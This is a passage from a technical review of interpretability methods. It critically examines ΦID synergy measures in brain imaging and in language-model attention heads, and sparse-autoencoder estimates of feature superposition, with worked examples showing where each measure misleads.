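ΦID therefore classifies information twice, by how the units hold it now and by how they will hold it at the next step. With four possibilities each time, there are 16 atoms. For example, Unq₁→Unq₂ is information that only unit 1 holds now and only unit 2 will hold next, so it has moved from one unit to the other. In each of these three systems from Mediano and colleagues, one bit passes from present to future, and all of it falls into a single atom:

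| System | What happens at each step | Atom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer | Unit 2 copies unit 1's last value, and unit 1 takes a random value | Unq₁→Unq₂ |
| XOR | Unit 1 becomes the XOR of both last values, and unit 2 takes a random value | Syn→Unq₁ |
| Preserved parity | Both units take random values, but if they matched before, they match again, and if they differed, they differ again | Syn→Syn |

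In the last system, the two units together predict only whether their next values will match, not what either value will be. Neither unit alone gives any information about the future. An older measure, which subtracts each unit's information about its own future from the total, gives 1 bit for all three systems and so does not distinguish them.

Solving for the 16 unknowns requires 16 equations. Nine come from mutual informations, because we can pair unit 1, unit 2 or both in the present with unit 1, unit 2 or both in the future. Six more come from ordinary redundancies, three for what the two present values share about each future target and three for what the two future values share about each present target. The last equation needs a formula for double redundancy, which is the information that both units hold now and both will hold next. As with PID, the theory does not include this formula.

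The studies of brains and language models use only two of the atoms, persistent redundancy (Red→Red) and persistent synergy (Syn→Syn). *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* calls the information in such analyses intrinsic, as opposed to extrinsic information about a stimulus or a choice. Mediano and colleagues add that atoms computed from observations alone describe predictive relationships, not causal ones.

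### Regions of the resting brain

In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues analyzed functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, from 100 people at rest. They divided each brain into 232 regions and computed persistent synergy and redundancy for all 26,796 pairs of regions, treating the signals as Gaussian.

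Luppi and colleagues then added up each region's synergy with all other regions and ranked the regions by the total. They did the same for redundancy and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A positive score means a region ranks higher for synergy than for redundancy. They note that the score is relative, so a region with a positive score may still have more redundancy than synergy.

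The regions with relatively more redundancy were mainly those for movement and the primary senses. Those with relatively more synergy were mainly association areas, especially in the default mode network, which is active when people are not focused on an outside task, and in a network for executive control. Luppi and colleagues compared this map with a database of thousands of published brain-imaging studies. The more redundant regions matched terms such as vision, hearing and motion, and the more synergistic regions matched social cognition, memory and cognitive control. Redundancy was relatively strong between regions with a direct anatomical connection, and synergy between regions without one.

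For comparison, they analyzed 19 scanning sessions from 10 awake macaques. Synergy made up a larger share of the total information in humans than in macaques, while the share of redundancy was the same. The prefrontal cortex, which is among the most synergistic areas in humans, tended toward redundancy in macaques.

The human scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds and the macaque scanner every 2.6 seconds. To check whether this caused the difference, Luppi and colleagues simulated human scans at the slower rate. In these simulations, human brains still had a larger share of synergy than macaque brains, but also a somewhat larger share of redundancy. The study compared human and chimpanzee anatomy but did not measure synergy in chimpanzees. Regions that take up more cortex in humans than in chimpanzees tended to have higher synergy scores in humans.

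Luppi and colleagues measured the information that two regions carry about their own next state, and a region that is redundant by that measure can carry synergistic information about something else. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* recorded from the surface of the cortex in five awake marmosets that heard unexpected sounds. The signals carried synergistic information about the mismatch between expected and actual sounds, even within the auditory cortex.

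### Attention heads over 100 tokens

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied the same procedure to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. Attention heads took the place of brain regions, and each generated token counted as one time step. The models generated 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting a sentence to writing a comforting dialogue.

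At every token, a head produces a vector, which is a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. ΦID needs one number per head, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the vector's length, or L2 norm:

$$a(h,t) = \lVert o_{h,t} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j o_{h,t,j}^2}$$

where $o_{h,t}$ is the output of head $h$ at token $t$. They computed persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads, averaged over prompts and over each head's partners, and subtracted the ranks as in the brain study.

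In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, heads in the middle layers leaned toward synergy, and heads in the early and late layers leaned toward redundancy. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern in its experts, which are subnetworks activated selectively for each token. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers rescaled each model's scores from 0 to 1. The resulting curves show where a model is relatively synergistic, but not how much synergy it has or whether synergy exceeds redundancy anywhere.

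In the earliest snapshots of Pythia-1B, synergy scores had no regular relation to depth. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not explain it.

To test whether the synergistic heads matter, the researchers then switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones. The probabilities changed more than when they switched off heads in random order. The same was true for the experts in DeepSeek.

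In a second test, the researchers measured accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH, because a change in probabilities does not necessarily mean worse performance. They added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the redundant heads, or a random selection of heads. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the synergistic heads and least when they added it to the redundant ones.

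They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half, or a random half. They ran each version five times. Under reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its advantage was about 1.4 over the random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between runs. Under supervised training, in which the model imitates given solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly.

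With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in a standard t-test, so the advantage over random heads is much less certain than the advantage over redundant heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two kinds of training to reinforcement learning promoting generalization and supervised training promoting memorization, but the two also used different datasets, which could have contributed.

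### Persistent synergy without interaction

The paper's Methods section gives the formula for $I_{min}$, but Riedl and Rosas say the analysis used minimum mutual information (MMI). Rosas co-authored both papers. Luppi and colleagues also used MMI. Riedl and Rosas call MMI standard for Gaussian variables but warn that it may not suit other data. A head's norm can be only approximately Gaussian, because the length of a vector is never negative.

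A more basic problem arises even with perfectly Gaussian signals, and a two-bit example shows it. Suppose two units each hold a random bit, never change it, and never interact. The TDMI is 2 bits. We would expect 1 bit in Unq₁→Unq₁, 1 bit in Unq₂→Unq₂, and none elsewhere.

MMI does assign those 2 bits, but it also assigns 2 bits to Syn→Syn. The total is still 2 bits because MMI assigns 1 bit each to Red→Syn and Syn→Red, and −1 bit each to the four atoms that link one unit's unique information with synergy. MMI fails here for the same reason it fails with two coin flips in an ordinary PID. As a result, it assigns two unrelated memories twice as much persistent synergy as the preserved-parity system, where the information really is available only from the pair.

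Now take two Gaussian signals. Each one's next value is 0.8 times its current value plus random noise, and neither affects the other. They can still be correlated if their noise is. MMI gives these values in bits:

| Correlation between the signals | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

In this model, synergy and redundancy always add up to 1.47 bits, so the difference between them only reflects how weakly the signals are correlated. Luppi and colleagues justify MMI by noting that most redundancy measures coincide for Gaussian variables. But Barrett showed this for a target that is a single number, and the joint future of two units is two numbers. For the uncorrelated pair with the joint future as the target, the Gaussian version of BROJA yields 0.74 bits of unique information for each signal and no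 synergy.

A brain region or an attention head could therefore rank as synergistic because its activity is steady over time and unlike that of other units, even if it combines no information with them. The brain data are consistent with this possibility, since pairs of regions with more similar activity tended to have more redundancy and less synergy. However, the two rankings of regions were not exact opposites, as the confidence interval for their correlation ran from −0.51 to −0.28.

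In one test of their map against artificial data, Luppi and colleagues scrambled each region's signal, preserving its steadiness over time but removing its correlations with other regions. The links between the map and features of brain anatomy disappeared. Steadiness alone therefore does not explain the map, but differences in correlation still could, because the scrambling removed those too. A more direct test would rank regions by their average correlation with other regions and check what the synergy ranking adds.

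The same test would be useful for language models. The middle-layer peak might mean that the norms of middle-layer heads rise and fall together less than those of early and late heads. That would still be a learned property, since the peak was absent at the start of Pythia's training, but it would not show that heads integrate information.

It could also explain why, in both the brain study and the language model study, the network of synergistic pairs was well connected overall while the network of redundant pairs split into clusters. Two heads that both closely resemble a third usually resemble each other, so similarity, unlike dissimilarity, tends to produce clusters.

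The ablation results fit this reading too. If no other head behaves like a given head, the model may have no substitute when that head is removed. The ranking could then be a good guide to which heads matter, whether or not it measures synergy.

*DIPHINE* (2026) estimates ΦID with diffusion models, neural networks that learn a distribution by removing noise from samples. This can avoid the Gaussian assumption, but even with better estimates, someone must choose a definition of redundancy.

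### Same-layer controls

Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while randomly chosen heads are spread across the whole model. The study does not describe choosing the random heads from the same layers as the synergistic ones. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads therefore damages a few neighbouring layers heavily, while the random control damages the whole model lightly. The greater loss of accuracy could come from the location or concentration of the damage rather than from the synergy of individual heads.

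Researchers disagree about how important middle layers are. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies that removed or skipped middle layers with little loss in performance, and others that found these layers essential for generalizing to new kinds of data. They suggest that the removal studies used tasks that need little integration of information.

Comparing heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations. If the more synergistic heads in a layer matter more than the less synergistic ones, depth cannot be the reason. The fine-tuning experiment needs the same control, because the synergistic half of the heads is mostly in the middle layers and the redundant half is mostly in the early and late layers.

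### What the norm discards

The L2 norm keeps the length of a head's output and discards its direction. Suppose a head outputs the vector (3, 4) when the text is French and (4, 3) when it is German. Both vectors have length 5, so the head's time series is constant and has no entropy. ΦID would find neither synergy nor redundancy for this head, even though later layers could read the language from its output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and suggest measures that take direction into account.

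A head's output can also have a large norm but little effect on the rest of the network. The paper's formula takes the norm before the model multiplies the output by the output matrix, which converts it into a form the rest of the network can use and may shrink it.

While a model processes one token, heads in lower layers pass their results to heads in higher layers. ΦID, as used here, does not measure these interactions directly because its time step is one token. It treats all heads at that token as simultaneous and measures how they predict the next token's norms. For example, if layer 10 combines two facts supplied by heads in layers 3 and 5 within the same step, ΦID does not directly measure that combination.

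A head's score also doesn't indicate what the head encodes. A head near the top of the ranking might track quotation marks, verb tense or the subject of a conversation. The score depends on the other heads too, since it is an average over all of them and a rank among them.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues propose calculating synergy separately for each token, which would show when two heads interact. This would require a different measure, because MMI compares averages over the whole recording. Someone would still have to read the tokens with high synergy and work out what they have in common.

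### Answers and texts as targets

Other studies of language models choose a target that has content. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* uses the model's final answer as the target and the steps of its written reasoning as the sources. The method converts the steps and the answer into vectors, sorts these into a limited set of categories, and applies BROJA. A step counts as repetitive if its redundancy with all earlier steps exceeds both its unique information and its synergy by a chosen factor.

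The method does not need a correct reasoning process written by a person for comparison. On a benchmark where annotators had marked redundant steps, its accuracy at identifying them was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of methods based on similarity or information gain. For three models on school mathematics problems, the amount of repetition correlated strongly with reasoning length, at 0.73 to 0.95. The measure itself may produce part of that correlation, because it counts repetitive steps and longer answers have more steps.

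In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) used the text itself as the target. They took 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. They then left premises out of a language model's input to measure how much each one helps the model predict the words of the claim. With MMI, the average redundancy was 0.63 bits per token and the average synergy 0.32. When they paired claims with random premises, redundancy fell to 0.12 bits, so the measure depends on whether premises and claims belong together.

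On average, the two premises together provided 0.34 bits per token less than the sum of their separate contributions, and only 32% of claims had net synergy. For the other 68%, the co-information does not require any synergy, and the positive synergy values come from the choice of MMI. These figures do not support Goodall and colleagues' conclusion that the premises together provide more information than the sum.

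*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) studies models that have supposedly forgotten part of their training data. The sources in the decomposition are a model's internal representations of a text before and after unlearning, and the target is whether the text belonged to the data the model was meant to forget. This target is a label, but it comes from a list of deleted texts, so nobody has to judge what the texts mean.

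To measure redundancy, Goel and colleagues trained one simple classifier on each representation and required the two classifiers to make the same predictions. They counted what the classifiers could still predict under this restriction as knowledge left over after unlearning. Models with more leftover knowledge were more vulnerable to attacks that try to reconstruct the deleted data. A model that never saw the deleted texts would be a useful baseline, because a classifier might separate those texts from others by topic alone.

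All three of these studies use texts or whole representations as sources, so their results do not describe individual units. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) does classify single attention heads in models that process both images and text. It estimates how much visual and language information each head carries by comparing the normal input with altered inputs that isolate one of the two.

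The classification's terms can mislead readers who know PID, however. An "information redundant" head is one that carries very little information, not one that shares its information with others. "Synergy heads" are the heads left over after the other types have been assigned. Since the sorting relies mainly on the amounts of visual and language information, a head can be a synergy head without having a large synergistic atom. The classification does show whether a head depends more on the image or on the text, which the ranking by norms cannot show.

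### Emergence as synergy

AI researchers often call a capability emergent when the parts of a system do not seem to explain it. Riedl and Rosas propose a stricter criterion, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They apply this idea to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

The study of attention heads does not meet this criterion by itself, because its target is the heads' future norms rather than a task outcome. Its accuracy tests connect synergistic heads to a task, but they measure the effect of damaging heads rather than the synergistic information heads carry about the correct answer.

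Riedl and Rosas also describe tests for emergence over time. One of them computes the synergy between two parts about their joint future. With MMI, two units that each keep their own bit and never interact have 1 bit of this synergy, so they pass. Another test uses a variable $V$ that describes the whole system:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive $\Psi$ means that the whole provides more information about its own future than its parts do separately, added together. This test needs no redundancy measure, but it too can be positive for parts that do not interact. Let $V$ be the sum of the two constant bits. $V$ predicts its own future perfectly, providing 1.5 bits of information about it. Each constant bit alone provides 0.5 bits, so $\Psi$ is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

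This matters for an experiment by Riedl in which ten AI agents each chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Both tests used the group's error as $V$ and gave positive results. Agents that repeat their own habits could also produce positive values, so the evidence for emergence depends on the null models, one of which was designed to account for each agent's consistency over time. The experiment also compared two redundancy measures, MMI and $I_{min}$, but both fail on two independent coin flips, so their agreement does little to rule out this error.

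Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not specify which parts, target, time scale or redundancy measure to use. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, a head, an expert or a whole layer. They recommend justifying these choices and checking whether the result holds under different ones. For the ranking of attention heads, the most informative checks would be to repeat it with a redundancy measure that assigns no synergy to unrelated signals, and with a description of each head's output that preserves its direction.

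## Counting features in superposition with sparse autoencoders

Neurons and attention heads are components of the network itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns new units from a layer's activations, each intended to represent one feature. If these units were reliable, we could count them to find out whether a layer has more features than dimensions, without anyone having to name the features.

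### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run the network on many inputs and record the activations $x$ of one layer with $N$ neurons. From each $x$, the SAE computes $D$ new numbers, called latents, and uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i d_i$$

Because ReLU outputs are never negative, a latent is either silent or positively active. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's direction in the layer, and all the directions together form the dictionary. $D$ is usually much larger than $N$. Training minimizes

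$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most latents silent on any one input. None of this requires labels.

The researcher chooses the number of latents, $D$, so it is not a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues mention dictionaries with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude latents were in use. The Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of SAEs, warns that 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features, because many latents probably overlap.

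An SAE can also divide features in unhelpful ways. In splitting, one feature becomes several narrower latents. In absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one in some contexts. For example, a latent for words that begin with a certain letter may not activate on one such word because that word has its own latent. An inactive latent therefore doesn't prove that the feature is absent.

### Effective features

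Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight latents by how much the SAE uses them. Each latent's share is its total activation over all inputs, divided by the total activation of all latents:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

where $s$ runs over the inputs. The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and the degree of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons:

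$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Suppose an SAE for a layer of two neurons has four latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits, so $F$ is $2^{1.75}$ = 3.36 and $\psi$ is 1.68. (The base is 2 instead of $e$ because the entropy is in bits, but the result is the same.) With four equal shares, $F$ would be 4. If one latent accounted for nearly all the activation, $F$ would be close to 1.

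Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the minimum number of neurons needed to carry the features without interference. They define superposition as compression beyond this lossless limit, so a ratio above 1 means that the layer's features are in superposition.

### Is the entropy a coding limit?

They justify this interpretation with Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the shortest average code length for messages with known probabilities. The theorem would apply directly if each input activated exactly one latent, with probability $p_i$, and we only had to transmit which one. But real inputs activate several latents at once and to different degrees, and the shares don't show which latents are active together.

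In this example, two latents are each either on (1) or off (0) and have equal shares. The third column shows the number of independent directions in which the pair varies, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues of its covariance matrix.

| Pattern | Information in the pair (bits) | Directions of variation | $F$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always on | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both on or both off, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 |
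| Exactly one on, each equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each on half the time, independently | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The information ranges from 0 to 2 bits, but $F$ is always 2.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, derive what an actual coding limit looks like for sparse features. If a feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a value worth $B$ bits, an optimal code needs the following fraction of a $B$-bit neuron to store it:

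$$R = (1-S) + \frac{-S\log_2 S - (1-S)\log_2(1-S)}{B}$$

For 20 equally active features and $B$ = 16, the total is 18.6 neurons if each feature is zero 10% of the time, but only 0.3 neurons if each is zero 99% of the time. $F$ is 20 in both cases.

$F$ can be smaller than the number of neurons needed for non-overlapping directions. For example, three latents with shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give $F$ = 1.48. In a layer of two neurons, $\psi$ would be 0.74, which should mean no superposition, but three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another.

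$F$ is better understood as a concentration index, which measures how evenly activation is distributed over the latents. According to the paper's appendix, ecologists use the same formula, called the Hill number, for the effective number of species in an ecosystem. The appendix also lists correlated, redundant and synergistic latents as cases where the measure fails.

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a lossy code for communicating activations and prefer descriptions that are accurate and short. They argue that optimizing only for reconstruction and sparsity leads to extremely wide dictionaries.

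The shares also depend on the penalty $\lambda$. Bereska and colleagues argue that a latent's optimal activation is proportional to its contribution to the reconstruction. But if we minimize their training loss for an active latent with a direction of length 1, we get

$$z_i = d_i\cdot\Big(x - \sum_{j\neq i} z_j d_j\Big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The first term is the contribution, and the penalty subtracts the same amount from strong and weak latents. If two latents contribute 1 and 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, their activations are 0.95 and 0.15. The weaker latent's share falls from 17% to 14%, and $F$ falls from 1.57 to 1.49. A stronger penalty therefore lowers the count even when the network and the latents' directions stay the same.

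### Toy models and dictionary size

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models, each of which represents 20 features with five neurons. The models differed in how often the features were zero. For each model, they calculated a reference value for superposition from the weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on the activations. The values from the SAEs correlated with the reference values at 0.94.

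An earlier measure, based on the total size of the weights, failed this test, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where the expected range was 1 to 4. The correlation of 0.94 supports using $F$ to rank networks, but a measure that was always 50% too high would correlate just as well. The toy models also fit an SAE's assumptions unusually well, because their features are sparse and correspond to directions.

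The next test used a network with 64 hidden neurons that learned three parity tasks of four bits each. Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a penalty of at least 0.1, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, $F$ kept growing at every size they tested, which they attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the latents altogether.

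If a latent with share $p$ splits into $k$ equal parts, the entropy rises by $p \ln k$, which multiplies $F$ by $k^p$. Splitting the largest latent in the two-neuron example in half raises $F$ from 3.36 to 4.76 and $\psi$ from 1.68 to 2.38, although the network has not changed. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings and not reading $F$ as a literal number of features.

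### Algorithms, grokking and a language model

The best evidence that $F$ can sometimes have an absolute meaning comes from transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Bereska and colleagues built some with Tracr, which compiles a readable program into a transformer's weights, and trained others from scratch. $F$ was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting.

The compiled reversal model used 45 dimensions, so its ratio $F/N$ was about 0.3. Compressing the model into fewer dimensions raised the ratio toward 1, as it must if $F$ stays the same while $N$ shrinks. Once $N$ reached $F$, further compression lowered both together, and performance eventually collapsed. The ratio never rose clearly above 1. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these tasks need most of their features on every input, whereas superposition works only if features are rarely active together.

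They also tracked $F$ during grokking, in a network trained on the same kind of remainder sums that Clauw and colleagues used, but dividing by 53. $F$ fell sharply when the network began to solve new sums, which fits the idea that it replaced many memorized answers with a compact rule. During training, $F$ correlated at 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of model complexity based on how the loss behaves near the learned weights. The experiment used a single random seed.

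Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents each for Pythia-70M, a small language model. $F$ was generally highest in the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, and lowest in attention. It peaked in an early MLP, fell in the middle layers, rose again, and finally declined.

The paper gives two values for that peak. The text reports about 21,000 active latents in "MLP 1", which amounted to 5,600 effective features. A figure caption gives 10,000 effective features for the same MLP, or 20 times the number of neurons. With 512 dimensions, the ratio is 19.5 for 10,000 features and 10.9 for 5,600. The text also gives a factor of 20, which matches only the higher value. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Both ratios are far above 1, but neither count should be quoted as the number of features in the layer.

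The 512 "neurons" are the dimensions of the MLP's output, not its hidden neurons. Each dimension combines the activity of many hidden neurons, so the ratio does not measure how many features an individual neuron in this MLP carries.

In another application of $F$, Shi and colleagues tested the hypothesis that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. If it does, training a network to resist such inputs (adversarial training) should reduce superposition. After this training, $F$ rose to as much as twice its original value in networks that distinguished two classes, but fell by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Shi and colleagues contrast this with toy models by Gorton and Lewis, in which a different measure of features per dimension fell under adversarial training. The two measures count different things,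 so the results need not conflict.

### How much of a dimension a feature has to itself

Feature capacity, an earlier measure by Scherlis and colleagues, scores each feature separately. Let $w_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with a length that reflects how strongly the layer represents it. Then

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others. It is 1/2 for each of two features with opposite directions, 2/3 for each of three features spaced evenly in a plane, and 2/5 for each of five. The capacities never add up to more than the number of neurons, so they show how features divide the available dimensions.

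Scherlis and colleagues used a simplified model to work out when it helps for features to share a dimension. For features that average zero, sharing helps when the fourth moment is more than three times the squared variance, which requires occasional large values. If a feature is +1 or −1 with total probability $p$, and otherwise 0, the ratio of its fourth moment to its squared variance is $1/p$, so sharing helps when $p$ is below one third. When this condition holds, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share.

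*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that this kind of score ignores size, so a feature that the network has dropped could still score 1. Its example has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third with the tiny direction (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), for which it reports a score of 1. However, its formula omits a step that scales $w_i$ to length 1, and the formula above gives the third feature a capacity of about 2 × 10⁻¹². The warning does apply to a direction at right angles to all the others, which has a capacity of 1 however small it is.

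Capacity describes the geometry of the features, not whether they can be recovered. With three features spaced evenly in a plane, a simple ReLU decoder recovers the exact value of a feature that is active alone. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer looks the same as when none is active. Each feature's capacity is 2/3 in both cases.

Unlike $F$, capacity describes a single feature, but computing it requires the feature directions, which researchers know only in toy models. They could use an SAE's directions instead. But if the SAE had split a feature into two latents with nearly the same direction, each latent would have a capacity of at most about 1/2, and the feature would wrongly appear to share its dimension with another feature.

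### The covariance spectrum and dropout

Marshall and Kirchner calculate the covariance matrix of a layer's activations and rank its eigenvalues, without using a dictionary. Each eigenvalue measures how much the activations vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, a few directions account for most of the variation and the code is redundant. If they fall slowly, the layer uses more of its available space. The eigenvalues often follow a power law, whose exponent describes how quickly they fall.

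In an image autoencoder, the exponent was just below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle layers, and below −1 again in the last layers, so the middle layers were the least redundant. In a language model, the exponent stayed above −1 throughout.

They also showed the image network a smoothly moving dot and projected each layer's activations onto three random directions, so that the projection traced a curve as the dot moved. The curve jumped about in layers with an exponent above −1, but was smoother and retained some of the dot's motion in layers with an exponent below −1. This test can show whether a layer preserves smooth changes in the input, but the random directions have no individual meaning.

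The spectrum cannot detect superposition, because $N$ neurons have at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues no matter how many features they encode. It cannot detect polysemantic neurons either, because rotating a code can make every neuron respond to several features without changing the eigenvalues.

Bereska and colleagues considered applying a similar analysis to the latents, which would account for correlations between them. They rejected it because they expected the latents' covariance matrix to have at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues too. That limit holds for linear latents but not for ReLU latents. For example, if a single neuron ($N = 1$) takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the covariance matrix of the latents $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has two nonzero eigenvalues. The analysis may therefore be worth reconsidering.

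Marshall and Kirchner argue that dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, encourages polysemantic neurons. This seems at first to conflict with Bereska and colleagues' finding that dropout reduced $F$ by up to 50% in the parity networks.

Marshall and Kirchner reason that if a code has no redundancy and each layer loses 20% of its neurons, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the original capacity remains after five layers. A redundant code can repair the losses at each layer and keep 80%. In their image networks, more dropout made the eigenvalues fall faster and, in later layers, drop in something like a step, which is typical of error-correcting codes.

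Redundancy can make neurons more polysemantic and reduce the number of features at the same time. Suppose four neurons hold four features, one each. $F$ is 4 if all are equally active, and losing a neuron destroys a feature. Now let the neurons hold only two features, as follows:

$$h_1 = h_2 = \frac{f_1+f_2}{2}, \qquad h_3 = h_4 = \frac{f_1-f_2}{2}$$

Every neuron now responds to both features, and we can recover both after losing any one neuron. But $F$ and the number of nonzero eigenvalues have each fallen from 4 to 2. Marshall and Kirchner distinguish this kind of code from a dense superposition code, which dropout damages.

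Bereska and colleagues propose the same explanation, that copies use up capacity and leave room for fewer features. $F$ fell less in wider networks, which have more room, and this supports their explanation. However, accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the network may have failed to learn some of the lost features. Measuring redundancy and $F$ in the same networks would help separate the two effects.

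### Can activations alone establish superposition?

When the ratio of SAE latents to dimensions is above 1, the latents' directions cannot all be perpendicular. This alone does not establish that the network uses superposition, because the SAE's latents may not match the network's features.

Even a single neuron can have $\psi$ = 2 without superposition. Suppose its value is −1, 0 or 1, with −1 and 1 equally common. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs one latent for positive values and another for negative ones, which gives $F$ = 2 and $\psi$ = 2. The neuron might encode two sparse features with opposite directions, which would be superposition, or one signed feature, such as whether a review is negative, neutral or positive. The activations are identical in both cases. This effect could at most double the ratio for a layer of independent signed features, so it would not by itself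 explain a ratio of 11 or 20 in Pythia-70M.

Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction does not identify the network's feature directions without further assumptions. They cite mathematical results in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. They also describe a study that found direct but incomplete evidence in a language model. The sum of three neurons almost perfectly distinguished a compound word from other word pairs, although each neuron also responded to unrelated text. That study's researchers interpreted this as superposition but did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

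The count also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the number of overlapping features per dimension that a given class of decoders can recover to a stated accuracy. A single neuron that stores two sparse features as $f_1 - f_2$ has a packing degree of 2 if any decoder is allowed, but 0 if the decoder must be linear and explain more than half of each feature's variance.

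The choice of decoder also affects how wide a layer has to be. If one linear map must recover every combination of $k$ active features, the width must grow almost with the square of $k$. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each activation need a width only roughly proportional to $k$. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, which places it between these two, so it may miss features that a more powerful decoder could recover.

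Dictionaries can also differ between training runs. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that were trained only to preserve the model's output and learned different latents from different random starting points. $F$ might still be similar across runs, because two dictionaries with different latents can have similar shares, but a claim about what a particular latent encodes would not hold from one run to the next.

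Some latents may also reflect activity that has little effect on the model's output. In a case study that Shi and colleagues review, a standard SAE used 593 latents for the area around one direction with high variance. Replacing the activity along that direction with activity from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE trained partly on the model's output used only two latents for the same area. Since $F$ weights latents by activation, it can count many such latents as effective features.

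The most serious objection is that SAEs with nearly random dictionaries can score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, found this by training SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs did worse when researchers used the latents to control a model's behaviour on a specific task. A high score on the common tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's features. Random dictionaries would also be a useful baseline for $F$. If their values were similar to those of trained dictionaries, the count would reflect how SAEs distribute activation more than what the network has learned.

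### Partial information decomposition for latents

Bereska and colleagues suggest networks of mutual information between latents as one way to identify splitting. They do not apply a PID to their latents, though it could distinguish between kinds of overlap that $F$ treats alike.

Suppose a feature $T$ is present half the time. If two latents are copies of $T$, both carry the same one bit about it, so that bit is redundant. Suppose instead that an SAE has split $T$ into two latents, each active on a different half of the inputs that contain it. When a latent is active, $T$ is present. When it is silent, which happens three quarters of the time, $T$ is still present with probability 1/3. Each latent therefore carries 1 − 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.311 bits about $T$, while the pair carries 1 bit. The co-information is −0.377 bits, so every nonnegative decomposition contains at least 0.377 bits of synergy.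 This synergy arises because we need to know that both latents are silent to conclude that $T$ is absent.

Copied latents would appear as redundancy and split latents as net synergy, but only if we already had $T$, the feature the SAE was supposed to discover. We could use the model's next token as the target instead, but this would measure how two latents jointly predict the output, and two halves of a split feature might look unrelated if they favour different tokens.

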